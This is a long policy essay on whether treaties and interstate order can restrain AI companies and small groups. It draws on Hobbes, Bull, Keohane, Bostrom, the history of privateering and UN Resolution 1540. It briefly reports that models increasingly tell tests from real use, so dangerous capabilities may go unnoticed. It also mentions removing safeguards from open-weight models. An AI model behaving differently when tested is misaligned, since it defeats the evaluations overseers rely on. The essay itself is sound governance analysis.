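# Whether Rules Between States Can Restrain the Firms and Individuals Who Develop Dangerous AI

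## What it means for rules between states to reach private AI developers

International law works mainly between governments. A treaty binds the states that join it, and the United Nations Security Council can bind all UN members, but neither ordinarily gives a company duties that an international body can enforce against it. Yet companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some publish them as files that anyone can download and use, including small groups with no official standing. Whether rules between states can restrain these companies and groups is partly an old dispute about political order and partly a practical matter of legislation and inspection.

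### The argument for a single power

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust (which he called "diffidence") for safety, and glory over slights. His argument rests mainly on distrust. Someone who wants nothing from a neighbour may still strike first because the neighbour might, and the neighbour can reason the same way. Promises do not help, since nobody can make the other side keep them. Hobbes concluded that people without a common power to keep them in awe live in a condition of war, by which he meant a standing readiness to fight as much as the fighting itself. His solution was for everyone to submit to one sovereign strong enough to punish whoever breaks the peace.

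Nuclear weapons revived the argument on a larger scale. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, describe the "nuclear one-worlders", writers who thought the bomb had made separate states untenable. In 1947, James Burnham argued that the bomb would bring either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear arms. Once even a small state can destroy a large one, no state can protect its people by its own strength, and submitting to a common power starts to look like the better choice.

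The Leviathan argument about AI likewise holds that only a single power able to compel everyone can make people safe from dangerous AI. The essay *AI governance needs a theory of victory* states this idea most directly. It describes an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, that has the power to enforce "existential security", meaning lasting protection against human extinction or an equally final collapse. The first actor to gain a decisive lead might impose a halt on everyone else, or several actors might set up the enforcer by agreement. The essay also warns that a mistake in building the enforcer could lock the world into a terrible order, and that much about how to build it remains unclear.

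A thought experiment in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) helps explain why anyone would consider running that risk. In it, cheap glasses suddenly let everybody see through walls and clothing. A wearer might notice a friend's tumour in time to save a life, but in the short term the glasses would be a disaster for privacy and security. The harm comes from a capability that everyone holds and almost nobody can detect, not from a hostile government. A defender of the Leviathan argument can say that if advanced AI spread like that, agreements among governments would target the wrong people, and only a power that could watch and compel each individual would be enough.

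### Order without a sovereign

No government stands above states. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, which Jebari and Adler define as the lack of a supreme authority that can use coercion to resolve disputes or enforce law. Under anarchy, states still exchange ambassadors, carry one another's mail, keep most of their treaties and spend most years at peace with most other states. Even Hobbes, who compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, observed that their rivalry does not produce the misery of individuals without a ruler, because kings protect the industry of their subjects.

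Interstate order is the pattern of rules, institutions and restraint that states keep among themselves without a common government. One argument against a world sovereign is that if states have managed to live with nuclear weapons under interstate order, they may be able to live with dangerous AI in the same way, so a world sovereign would be an unnecessary gamble. This argument rests on two accounts of how interstate order works.

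Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar, held in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states form a society when they recognise some common interests and values, regard themselves as bound by common rules, and share in the working of common institutions. Bull's institutions are mainly habits and practices that help states reach their common goals, as Kerr (2018) explains in *Bull, Hedley (1932–1985)*, rather than organisations with a headquarters and staff. He counted five: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the special role of the great powers. War is on the list because states have used it to enforce rules and to stop any one state from dominating the rest. In Bull's view, these practices give some permanence to collaboration between states and correct their tendency to lose sight of shared interests.

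Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, explained cooperation less by shared values and more by self-interest. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) answered a theory that economic cooperation depends on a dominant state, or hegemon, such as the United States after 1945. He granted that a hegemon often helps to create cooperative arrangements but denied that they must decay when it declines. He distinguished harmony, in which each party's policies already suit the others, from cooperation, in which governments adjust conflicting or potentially conflicting policies to one another.

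On this account, a regime makes the adjustment worthwhile. A regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which the parties' expectations converge in some area, such as trade. It spares governments from renegotiating the basic rules each time a new question comes up. It also gives them a standard for judging each other's conduct, so a reputation for keeping agreements becomes an asset. A regime does not enforce agreements from above. Keohane thought it usually impossible to create international institutions with authority over states, because governments value their autonomy too highly.

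His example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty. Without it, a government's discrimination against one trading partner would have been a single unfriendly act. Under GATT, it violated a general rule, which justified retaliation and cast doubt on the government's word on many other issues. In game theory terms, the regime turned a one-time game into a repeated one, in which cheating is much less advantageous.

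Bull and Keohane disagree about why states restrain themselves, but both treat states as the members of the international order. In Bull's society, states send the ambassadors and maintain the balance of power. Keohane's general definition of cooperation leaves room for individuals and organisations, and he mentions nongovernmental actors, but his formal statement of it refers to one government's policies and how its partners regard them. Private firms appear in his discussion of trade as industries that lose from foreign competition and press their governments for protection, while the governments negotiate, acquire reputations and suffer retaliation.

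The case for stronger world institutions also often focuses on relations between states. Jebari and Adler trace the danger from AI to arms races between great powers, and to mistrust and free-riding that leave global regulation too weak. They judge terrorist attacks with today's weapons unlikely to cause destruction on the scale of human extinction. Their "world system of governance" could be anything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a central monopoly on force. So much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how governments should deal with each other, and settling it would not necessarily show how to stop a company from developing dangerous AI.

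### Who makes dangerous AI, and what makes it dangerous

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes AI development as concentrated in a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe, which can operate in several national jurisdictions at once. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford University's AI Index. In 2021 the US government allocated 1.5 billion dollars to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. The same article describes international organisations as badly suited to letting companies participate directly, and often firmly opposed to it.

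These figures are some years old, and they show where power over AI lies without showing that governments have lost their grip on it. Concentration can even help a regulator, since a few large firms with known addresses are easier to supervise than a scattered population. How much it helps depends on which kind of private actor is in question. All of them are non-state actors in the ordinary sense, meaning persons, companies or groups that do not act as organs of a state. (Resolution 1540, the Security Council's 2004 measure on weapons of mass destruction, uses a narrower definition.)

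Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They need a great deal of compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips) to train and run their models. They also have offices, bank accounts, employees and customers, and a government can reach them through any of these.

Publishers of open-weight models release a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have both done this, and a publisher may also be a frontier developer. A state can locate the publisher as it can any other company, but once the parameters are released, the publisher no longer decides who uses the model or for what.

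Small groups and individuals do not train frontier models. They use a company's model through its ordinary service or adapt an open-weight model, perhaps by removing its developer's safeguards. A government may not know about them until they have caused harm.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. The Leviathan argument is strongest for a narrower range of dangerous AI, namely systems that could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks and systems that people could lose control of, with no clear way to regain it.

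The evidence differs from one danger to the next. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though it did not show that they would. Criminals and groups linked to states have used AI tools in real cyber attacks, but much of what is known about these cases comes from the AI companies' own security analyses. Models have also become better at distinguishing a test from real use, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed before release. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, and most of these efforts are voluntary.

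### Four steps from a treaty to a penalty

Four things have to happen for a rule between states to restrain a private firm. An everyday example from civil aviation is the airworthiness certificate, which attests that an aircraft is fit to fly.

1. *A duty binds the state.* The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, requires every aircraft that flies internationally to have a certificate of airworthiness that its state of registration has issued or accepted as valid. Airlines are not parties to the treaty.
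2. *The state makes the duty law.* The United States, for instance, prohibits anyone from operating a civil aircraft without a valid certificate. The duty now falls on the airline.
3. *Someone detects breaches.* Inspectors from the national regulator examine aircraft and maintenance records.
4. *Someone punishes breaches.* The regulator can fine the airline, or suspend the certificate and so keep the aircraft on the ground.

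A rule can fail at any of these points. A government may sign a treaty and never legislate, or pass a good law but hire no inspectors. A fine may be so small that a firm treats it as a running cost. To succeed, a rule must give a firm considering a breach good reason to expect discovery and a serious penalty. It can succeed without perfect obedience, as airline safety rules do even though some airlines break them and get away with it.

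The accounts of Bull and Keohane help most with the first two steps, explaining why a government would accept a duty and why it would keep its word to other governments. Aviation has mechanisms for holding governments to their word. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for the field, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the European Union publishes a list of carriers that may not fly there. Detection and punishment depend much more on domestic enforcement, in which a state applies its own law to people and firms within its jurisdiction. This requires competent officials and a willingness to use them against companies that may be rich, popular or strategically valuable.

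Aviation is also an easy case for enforcement, because aircraft are large, carry registration marks, and have to land somewhere, usually at an airport where officials are present. An inspector has far less to observe when someone modifies a downloaded model on rented computers.

A state that cannot or will not act against dangerous private conduct on its territory is a safe haven for those who engage in it. International law partly addresses this through due diligence, the duty of a state to take reasonable measures to stop private persons on its territory from seriously harming other states, as when a factory's fumes drift over a border. A government that took reasonable measures has met this duty even if the harm occurs. Other states can also apply their own law to conduct or firms outside their territory, which is called extraterritorial jurisdiction. For example, a country could penalise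 a foreign airline for its maintenance on a route between two other countries, though both would probably object. Companies sometimes make and police rules across borders themselves, as insurers and industry associations do. Such transnational private governance needs no treaty, but a firm that dislikes the rules can often leave.

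## Why order among states may leave private actors out

A government that breaks its word usually has to go on dealing with the governments it has wronged, and much of the order among states depends on this. The objection that this order may leave out private actors depends on it too. The mechanisms that restrain governments work best on parties that are few, long-lived, easy to identify and exposed to heavy losses, and many of the people who develop or use AI lack at least one of these features.

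### What the restraints on states require

Reciprocity is the simplest of these mechanisms. One government keeps a tariff low because its partner can raise its own in return. In a textbook game theory model, each side gains 3 in every round in which both cooperate, 1 in every round in which both cheat, and 5 in a round in which it alone cheats. A side that catches the other cheating never cooperates again. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a party gives the next round compared with the present one. It is low for a party that is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon. Lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while cheating is worth 5 now and *d*/(1 − *d*) later, so cooperation is at least as good as cheating when *d* is at least 0.5. Two governments that expect to be neighbours for a century easily meet this condition, but a group that plans to act once and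 vanish has a *d* close to zero and gains more by cheating.

The condition also depends on each side being able to see what the other has done. If the partner notices a breach only with probability *q*, cooperation is worthwhile only when *d* is at least 1/(1 + *q*). If the partner notices one breach in ten, the minimum *d* rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, and if breaches are never noticed, no amount of patience is enough.

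Breaking an agreement damages the violator's reputation and so its dealings with third parties, as in Keohane's account of the GATT, but only while others can identify the violator. A new government normally inherits its predecessor's treaties and debts, but a company can dissolve and its staff can found another, and an anonymous online group can change its name overnight.

The balance of power depends on rivals whose strength others can roughly measure and combine against. In a foreword to the 2002 edition of Bull's *The Anarchical Society*, Andrew Hurrell calls the balance of power the most important foundation of Bull's conception of international society, without which international law and shared values would be "so many castles in the air". But states do not form alliances against a start-up. Deterrence requires a known place to retaliate against, with something there that the attacker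 would hate to lose.

Large AI companies meet several of these conditions, since they are few, rich, easy to find and hoping to stay in business. Yet the usual penalties between states do not affect them directly. When one country recalls its ambassador from another, a company in the second country loses nothing unless its own government passes the pressure on. Small groups that misuse a model meet almost none of the conditions. For most of modern history this mattered less, because private groups could rarely do as much damage as armies. The objection is much stronger if technology allows them to.

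### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would be enough. In that case, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have warned colleagues without spreading the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students and dismissed lecturers would guess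 why, and foreign scientists would find the method for themselves. After the first explosions the state might confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. In the actual world, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state actor is believed ever to have had one. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and partly to the luck that bombs are hard to make.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Three features define the default condition:

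- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

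Deterrence fails in the worst cases because some people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would cause a catastrophe even if they were certain to be caught and punished. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which in a world of eight billion would mean over 8,000 people. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several powers of ten how many would be enough for a catastrophe. If that uncertainty is spread evenly over four powers of ten, halving the number lowers it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten, or 7.5 per cent of the range.

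The danger from private actors depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, since groups such as the sect Aum Shinrikyo have sought such weapons.

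Other vulnerabilities come from incentives. In one type, a few powerful actors have reason to do something disastrous, such as launching a nuclear strike before the other side does. Bostrom also includes a variant of the 1945 atomic test in which physicists see a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere but go ahead for fear that Germany will get the bomb first. He mentions that a few especially powerful non-state actors might be involved in such cases. AI companies racing each other despite a risk they all acknowledge would fit this type, while a small group misusing a model would fit the easy-bomb type.

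Bostrom treats the gaps in preventive policing and global governance as separate because closing one need not close the other. A government that perfectly controlled its own citizens could still launch a first strike. Better domestic control may even have made wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have relied on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Conversely, governments on excellent terms might still be unable to find someone building a bomb alone in a kitchen.

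Some technologies would require both cooperation among states and effective policing within them. Bostrom argues that if one malicious use of a biological agent could kill billions, even a single state without adequate controls would be unacceptable. In his view, a rich, well-run state that refused surveillance because its constitution protects privacy would still resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. He illustrates adequate policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review the footage. He calculates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

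He does not recommend building it. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he warns that such surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might never allow a better alternative. He argues for preparing early because such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond.

Companies' tests of how much their models help novices make biological weapons have been inconclusive, so it remains unsettled whether AI creates a vulnerability of the easy-bomb type. Bostrom's demand for nearly perfect prevention also applies only where one or a few successful attempts would be catastrophic. Enforcement that stops most AI-assisted fraud or ordinary cyber attacks, and makes the rest harder, would still be worthwhile.

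### Bull on private violence

Bull asked in the 1970s whether private violence was eroding the society of states. He saw the restriction of war to states as a gain, because the historical alternative had been "more ubiquitous violence". Hijackings and kidnappings by political groups in the years before his book appeared suggested that this restriction might be weakening.

He considered several arrangements that might replace the states system. The one that bears on private actors is the "new medievalism". In medieval Europe no ruler was supreme over a territory in the modern sense. A king shared authority with vassals below him and the Pope above him, and a knight might owe loyalty to more than one lord. Bull imagined a secular version in which states share authority with regional bodies, cities and transnational organisations until the idea of sovereignty no longer describes anything. *The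 Death of Belonging?* lists the five trends that he examined as possible signs of it:

- the regional integration of states
- the disintegration of states
- the resurgence of private international violence
- the rise of transnational institutions
- the technological unification of the world

Bull found no conclusive evidence that the states system was giving way to another form of universal political organisation, a point he repeats at the start of the next chapter, *The Obsolescence of the States System?*. He also did not think the change would be welcome, since a new medievalism that resembled the old one would contain more violence and insecurity than the states system does. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) interprets the whole book as an implicit defence of that system.

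Bull asked whether private groups were replacing states as the holders of political authority. The danger Bostrom describes does not depend on the answer, because a few people who claim no authority over anyone could release a pathogen while diplomatic relations and borders remained unchanged. Bull's question applies more to technology companies, because some of them exercise a kind of authority.

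### Companies with sovereign-like power

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection AI, argue that big technology firms have become "independent, sovereign actors" in the digital realms they created. They call this order "technopolar", meaning that technology companies hold the kind of power over their domains that only states used to hold. They argue that AI extends this power because the companies decide what the models can do and who may use them, and they alone understand most of what they are building.

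Bremmer and Suleyman concede that the firms lack sovereignty in the traditional sense and should not receive the rights of states. They still want companies to attend international summits and sign AI agreements, because they expect rules that leave out those who control the technology to fail. They also say that AI governance "can have no gaps", because one malign model could cause havoc everywhere.

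More recent figures give some support to the claim about knowledge and money. Segal (2026), in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at about 3.3 billion dollars in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than 109 billion of private investment in 2024. He thinks large firms could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over tax. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the internet, whose basic protocols came out of publicly funded research. Private firms built the foundations of today's AI, so governments have less influence over it and less knowledge of where it is going. Kim adds that the firms do not fully understand their models' capabilities either. Both points make the detection step harder, because an inspector may not know what to look for.

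Firms with this kind of power can still be subject to state control, however. Bremmer's example of technopolar power is Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian naval forces. Musk made a decision that presidents or defence ministers would normally make, although he had no courts, police or territory. By 2025, Bremmer had revised his view. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he wrote that governments had taken back some control through export bans and industrial policy, and that China had reined in its technology sector completely. In the United States, he saw a hybrid in which technology leaders were gaining influence inside the state instead of escaping it.

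*States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (Daugirdas 2026) argues that corporations are not the new sovereigns. Private actors take part in global governance when states let them in, and states can change their minds. At the World Health Organization, developing countries pushed through rules on dealings with private bodies after the Gates Foundation had become its second-largest contributor. In 2021 the Chinese government's campaign against digital platforms cut the value of Chinese technology companies by about a trillion dollars. Even a US administration hostile to regulating AI punished Anthropic for limiting how the military could use its models.

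Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, describe sovereignty both as an institution that depends on states excluding others and as a practice in which states often need companies to do their work. They expect states and companies to cooperate and compete, without companies replacing states.

This evidence weighs strongly against the claim that governments cannot coerce AI companies. It gives much weaker support to the claim that they will do so to protect people in other countries. Daugirdas's examples show governments defending their own authority. A government that depends on a company for military tools, or whose officials are close to its owners, may be able to stop a dangerous project but not want to.

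### Sovereigns over their own subjects

The oldest reply to the objection builds on Hobbes's remark, in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, that rival kings still protect their subjects' industry. Even if states have no common power above them, a company in California or Shenzhen is already subject to a state whose police and courts can seize its property and imprison its directors. On this view, restraining private AI developers does not require a world sovereign, because each state can control those in its own territory.

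The reply does not cover harm across borders, because Hobbes's sovereign protects its own subjects and the argument gives it no reason to protect foreigners from them. A government might tolerate a laboratory whose accidents would mostly harm foreigners, or a criminal group that attacks only foreign targets. International law tries to fill this gap with a duty of due diligence, and the history of private violence offers some evidence that states can make that duty work.

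Janice Thomson told that history in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994). For centuries European rulers licensed private violence abroad and profited from it. A shipowner with a letter of marque, a government licence to attack enemy shipping, could capture merchant vessels and keep much of the proceeds, while the same act without the letter was piracy. The English and Dutch East India companies raised armies and made treaties, and rulers openly hired soldiers from one another's lands. Private fighters were cheap, and a ruler could disown them when convenient. But they were hard to control. Privateers often turned to piracy when a war ended, and private expeditions drew governments into quarrels they had not chosen.

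During the nineteenth century states largely withdrew these permissions, without a world government to organise the change. The 1856 Declaration of Paris abolished privateering among its signatories. Neutrality laws, such as the early US act of 1794, prohibited private military expeditions against countries with which the government was at peace. Britain took over the East India Company's territories in 1858, after the Indian rebellion. In Thomson's account, states that claimed sole authority over violence leaving their territory also became answerable to one another for it.

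All four steps appear in this history. States accepted a duty and turned it into law, naval patrols found offenders, and courts or gunboats punished them. But the change took generations, and much of it came from governments ending a practice they had sponsored themselves. Private AI developers do not depend on a state licence in the same way. Pirates also need ships and harbours, which navies can find. Even so, piracy returned in force off Somalia in the 2000s, when the country had no effective government, and foreign warships had to do some of the policing that Somalia could not.

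Modern states still accept a shared responsibility for controlling private violence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council's Resolution 1373 called on all states to suppress terrorist funds and exchange information. In *How the normative resistance of anarchism shaped the state monopoly on violence*, Newell (2019) sees the resolution as a sign that officials recognise a common obligation to reassert that control. Newell also treats the state's monopoly on legitimate violence as an ideal that real states only approximate.

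### The weakest link

The safe haven is the hardest problem for this reply, and economists have a simple "weakest-link" model of it. In a 1983 article on public goods, Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying circular island called Anarchia, where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so one careless owner can flood everyone, however high the other dikes are.

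Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), applied the idea to global public goods. Smallpox eradication depended on the last country where the disease still circulated, which in 1977 was Somalia. Once every other country has done its part, the last one has good reason to finish, and rich countries have good reason to pay if it lacks the means. A safe haven for AI may have the opposite incentive, because lax rules could attract companies and tax revenue while most of the harm would fall elsewhere.

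The chance that every state enforces a rule on dangerous AI can fall sharply as the number of states grows. Suppose each state enforces the rule with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all 193 members of the United Nations enforce it is then 0.99^193, or about 14 per cent, and about two would be expected to fail. If only five states could host dangerous AI development, the chance that all five enforce the rule is about 95 per cent. To reach 95 per cent with 193 states, each would have to enforce the rule with a probability of about 0.9997.

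| States that could host the danger | Chance of no gap if failures are independent | Possible range if failures are linked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95–99% |
| 20 | 82% | 80–99% |
| 193 | 14% | 0–99% |

States' failures to enforce are probably not independent. The last column gives the range for the chance of no gap when each state still enforces with probability 0.99 but failures may be connected in any way. At one extreme, all states fail together or not at all, and the chance of no gap is 99 per cent. At the other, failures overlap as little as possible, so the risks add up. With five states the total is only 5 per cent and the independence assumption hardly matters, but with 193 it exceeds 100 per cent, so a gap could be certain.

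In practice, enforcement failures are likely to be correlated across countries, positively in some ways and negatively in others. Shared inspectors, common standards and pressure from a powerful state can make enforcement succeed in many places at once. But a crackdown in one country may send a developer to another, and a government that profits from lax rules gains more as its competitors tighten theirs.

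States also differ widely in how reliably they enforce rules. If 191 of them always enforced and the other two did so only 3.5 per cent of the time, the average would still be 99 per cent, but the chance of no gap would be about one in a thousand. Someone looking for a safe haven would choose one of those two. Gaps also become more likely over time. If five states each had an independent 99 per cent chance of enforcing the rules in any given year, the chance of ten years without a gap would be about 60 per cent. A gap leads to harm only if somebody uses it.

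The row of the table that applies to AI depends on whether models are being trained or run. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity in large clusters of AI chips, and China about 15 per cent. A handful of host states is a reasonable approximation for training the most capable models, but not for running existing ones. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that within three years of GPT-3's release, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. A capability that starts in two countries can therefore be within reach of people in most countries a few years later, and a rule that needed five reliable governments would then need many more.

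### What a world sovereign would still have to do

A world sovereign would help where the obstacle is a government that will not act. It could pass one law for everyone, so no government could refuse to sign a treaty or decline to legislate. It could also replace a negligent local official or move inspectors to the weakest district without asking another country's permission.

The sovereign would still have to find the laboratory or the small group, and then stop it. If it worked through 193 regional offices, each of which independently enforced the law with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them enforced it would again be about 14 per cent. The sovereign could improve on that figure by supervising the offices well, but if supervision failed, or somebody captured the central authority, enforcement could fail everywhere at once. Even on the smaller scale of existing states, many that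 have had a national police force and a single criminal code for a century or more still struggle to suppress organised crime.

Even Bostrom's Panopticon needs software that recognises a dangerous act and officers who respond in time. Replacing 193 governments with one would not reveal what someone is doing with a downloaded model. A world sovereign and a society of states must therefore be judged by the same four steps, and the sovereign's clearest advantage is in the first two.

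## Resolution 1540: obliging every state to police weapons of mass destruction

On 28 April 2004, the UN Security Council came close to making law for the whole world. With a single vote, it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all UN members to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. National governments remained responsible for passing the laws, detecting breaches and punishing them, and their record since then has been very uneven.

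### The Khan network and the attacks of 2001

Three treaties already covered these weapons: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, explains that negotiators drafted them mainly to stop weapons from spreading among states. The chemical convention also obliges its members to pass criminal laws that apply to private persons, and the biological convention imposes a similar but looser duty. Private groups stayed off the diplomatic agenda even after the sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. That changed with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made governments fear that people willing to kill thousands might obtain such weapons.

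Abdul Qadeer Khan's case showed that private parties could also be the sellers. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company, where he had access to designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He built a network of foreign suppliers for Pakistan's bomb program and later used it to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. B.S.A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, handled orders and payments. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, a family of Swiss engineers provided technical help, and a South African firm built piping for Libya's planned enrichment plant. The Malaysian company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

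The scheme collapsed in October 2003, when officials in an Italian port found centrifuge parts for Libya on a diverted German-owned ship. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, saying he had acted without his government's authority, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Intelligence services, not customs inspectors, had exposed him. Malaysia had no law requiring a licence for such exports, so its police held Tahir for about four years under a security law that allowed detention without trial. Courts in Germany, South Africa and Switzerland later convicted several suppliers, largely under laws those countries already had before Resolution 1540.

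The United States began pressing for a resolution before Khan's confession. President George W. Bush proposed one to the General Assembly in September 2003, and Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes how an American draft then circulated for months among the five permanent members, who can veto any resolution. More than a third of the UN's members spoke at an open debate on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote. According to Ahlström, most delegations supported the substance and most also had reservations about the procedure.

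The United States also asked for a power to seize weapons in transit. In 2002 Spanish forces had stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but had let it go because no law permitted its seizure. The Council refused the request, and under the final text, states are to act against smuggling only in ways consistent with existing international law.

### What the text requires

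The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace. Article 25 of the Charter commits members to carry out the Council's decisions. Only the paragraphs in which the Council "decides" something create legal duties, while those in which it "calls upon" states are recommendations.

A footnote in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. The definition depends on whether a state has authorised the activity, not on who employs the person. It therefore includes a government scientist who sells centrifuge designs without permission, even if he runs a state laboratory, but not a private company that handles enriched uranium under a government licence. As Ahlström points out, motive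 does not matter, so the definition covers a dealer after money as well as a terrorist. It is hard to apply in cases like Khan's, where outsiders may doubt a government's claim that it knew nothing. It would also exclude an AI company whose government had licensed the work.

The main duties are in three paragraphs.

- *Paragraph 1* forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons or their means of delivery.
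- *Paragraph 2* obliges states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and people who provide assistance or money.
- *Paragraph 3* obliges states to control the weapons and "related materials", meaning the equipment, technology and substances that could help somebody make them.

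Paragraph 3 has the greatest effect on ordinary business. If a vaccine manufacturer keeps cultures of a dangerous bacterium, the state must make sure that somebody accounts for them during production, use, storage and transport, and that the building has adequate physical protection. The state must also have border officials who can detect smuggling. If the firm wants to sell a fermenter abroad, the state needs a system for controlling the export, checking the final user and penalising violations. These rules apply to licensed companies as well as to criminals, so a state that only banned private weapons would not meet all its obligations.

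The wording leaves much to each government. The resolution repeatedly calls for "appropriate" and "effective" measures, but it sets no standard for either. Its definition of related materials refers to relevant treaties and arrangements without naming them. Ahlström adds that the negotiators published no drafting record, which lawyers normally consult when a text is ambiguous. Two governments can therefore pass quite different laws under the same paragraph and both claim to have complied.

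### Reports, matrices and experts

The resolution created the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, and asked every state to report to it within six months. The Committee was originally set up for two years, but the Council has repeatedly extended its mandate, including by ten years in both 2011 and 2022. In 2011 the Council also gave it a formal Group of Experts.

The experts use national reports and other official information to fill in a matrix for each country, a long standard form whose fields correspond to elements of the resolution. One field might cover a ban on making biological weapons, and another the penalties for exporting nuclear equipment without a licence. The United Nations' *1540 Matrices* stresses that the forms are meant to help states carry out the resolution and are "not a tool for measuring compliance".

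This arrangement is much weaker than the aviation audits described earlier. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, says the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted and may not tell a government directly how best to carry out the resolution. States can ask for a peer review, as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did together in 2017, but few have.

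Reporting started slowly, with only 59 of the UN's 191 members meeting the deadline of 28 October 2004. By comparison, 112 had reported on Resolution 1373, the Council's counter-terrorism measure, within about three months of its adoption in 2001. The number reporting on Resolution 1540 rose to 124 by December 2005 and 129 by April 2006. By the 2016 review, 91 per cent of members had reported, leaving about 17 that never had.

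More than half of the states that had not reported in 2006 were African, and many others were small Pacific islands. Ahlström notes that the states that had reported accounted for the overwhelming majority of trade in the relevant goods. That makes the early gap in reporting less alarming, though a smuggler can choose a country because it has little legitimate trade in them.

### How many of the measures exist

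The Committee's 2006 report gives an unusually concrete picture of national law two years after the resolution. The figures below come from Ahlström's summary of the report and are also compared with the UN's 191 members at the time.

| Measure reported by April 2006 | States | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls covering weapons-related items | 80 | 42% |
| Border controls covering such items | 77 | 40% |
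| Penalties in export control law | 69 | 36% |
| Control list with chemical items | 66 | 35% |
| Control list with nuclear items | 61 | 32% |
| Control list with biological items | 59 | 31% |
| Checks on the final use of exports | 49 | 26% |
| Controls on transfers of technology without physical goods | 38 | 20% |
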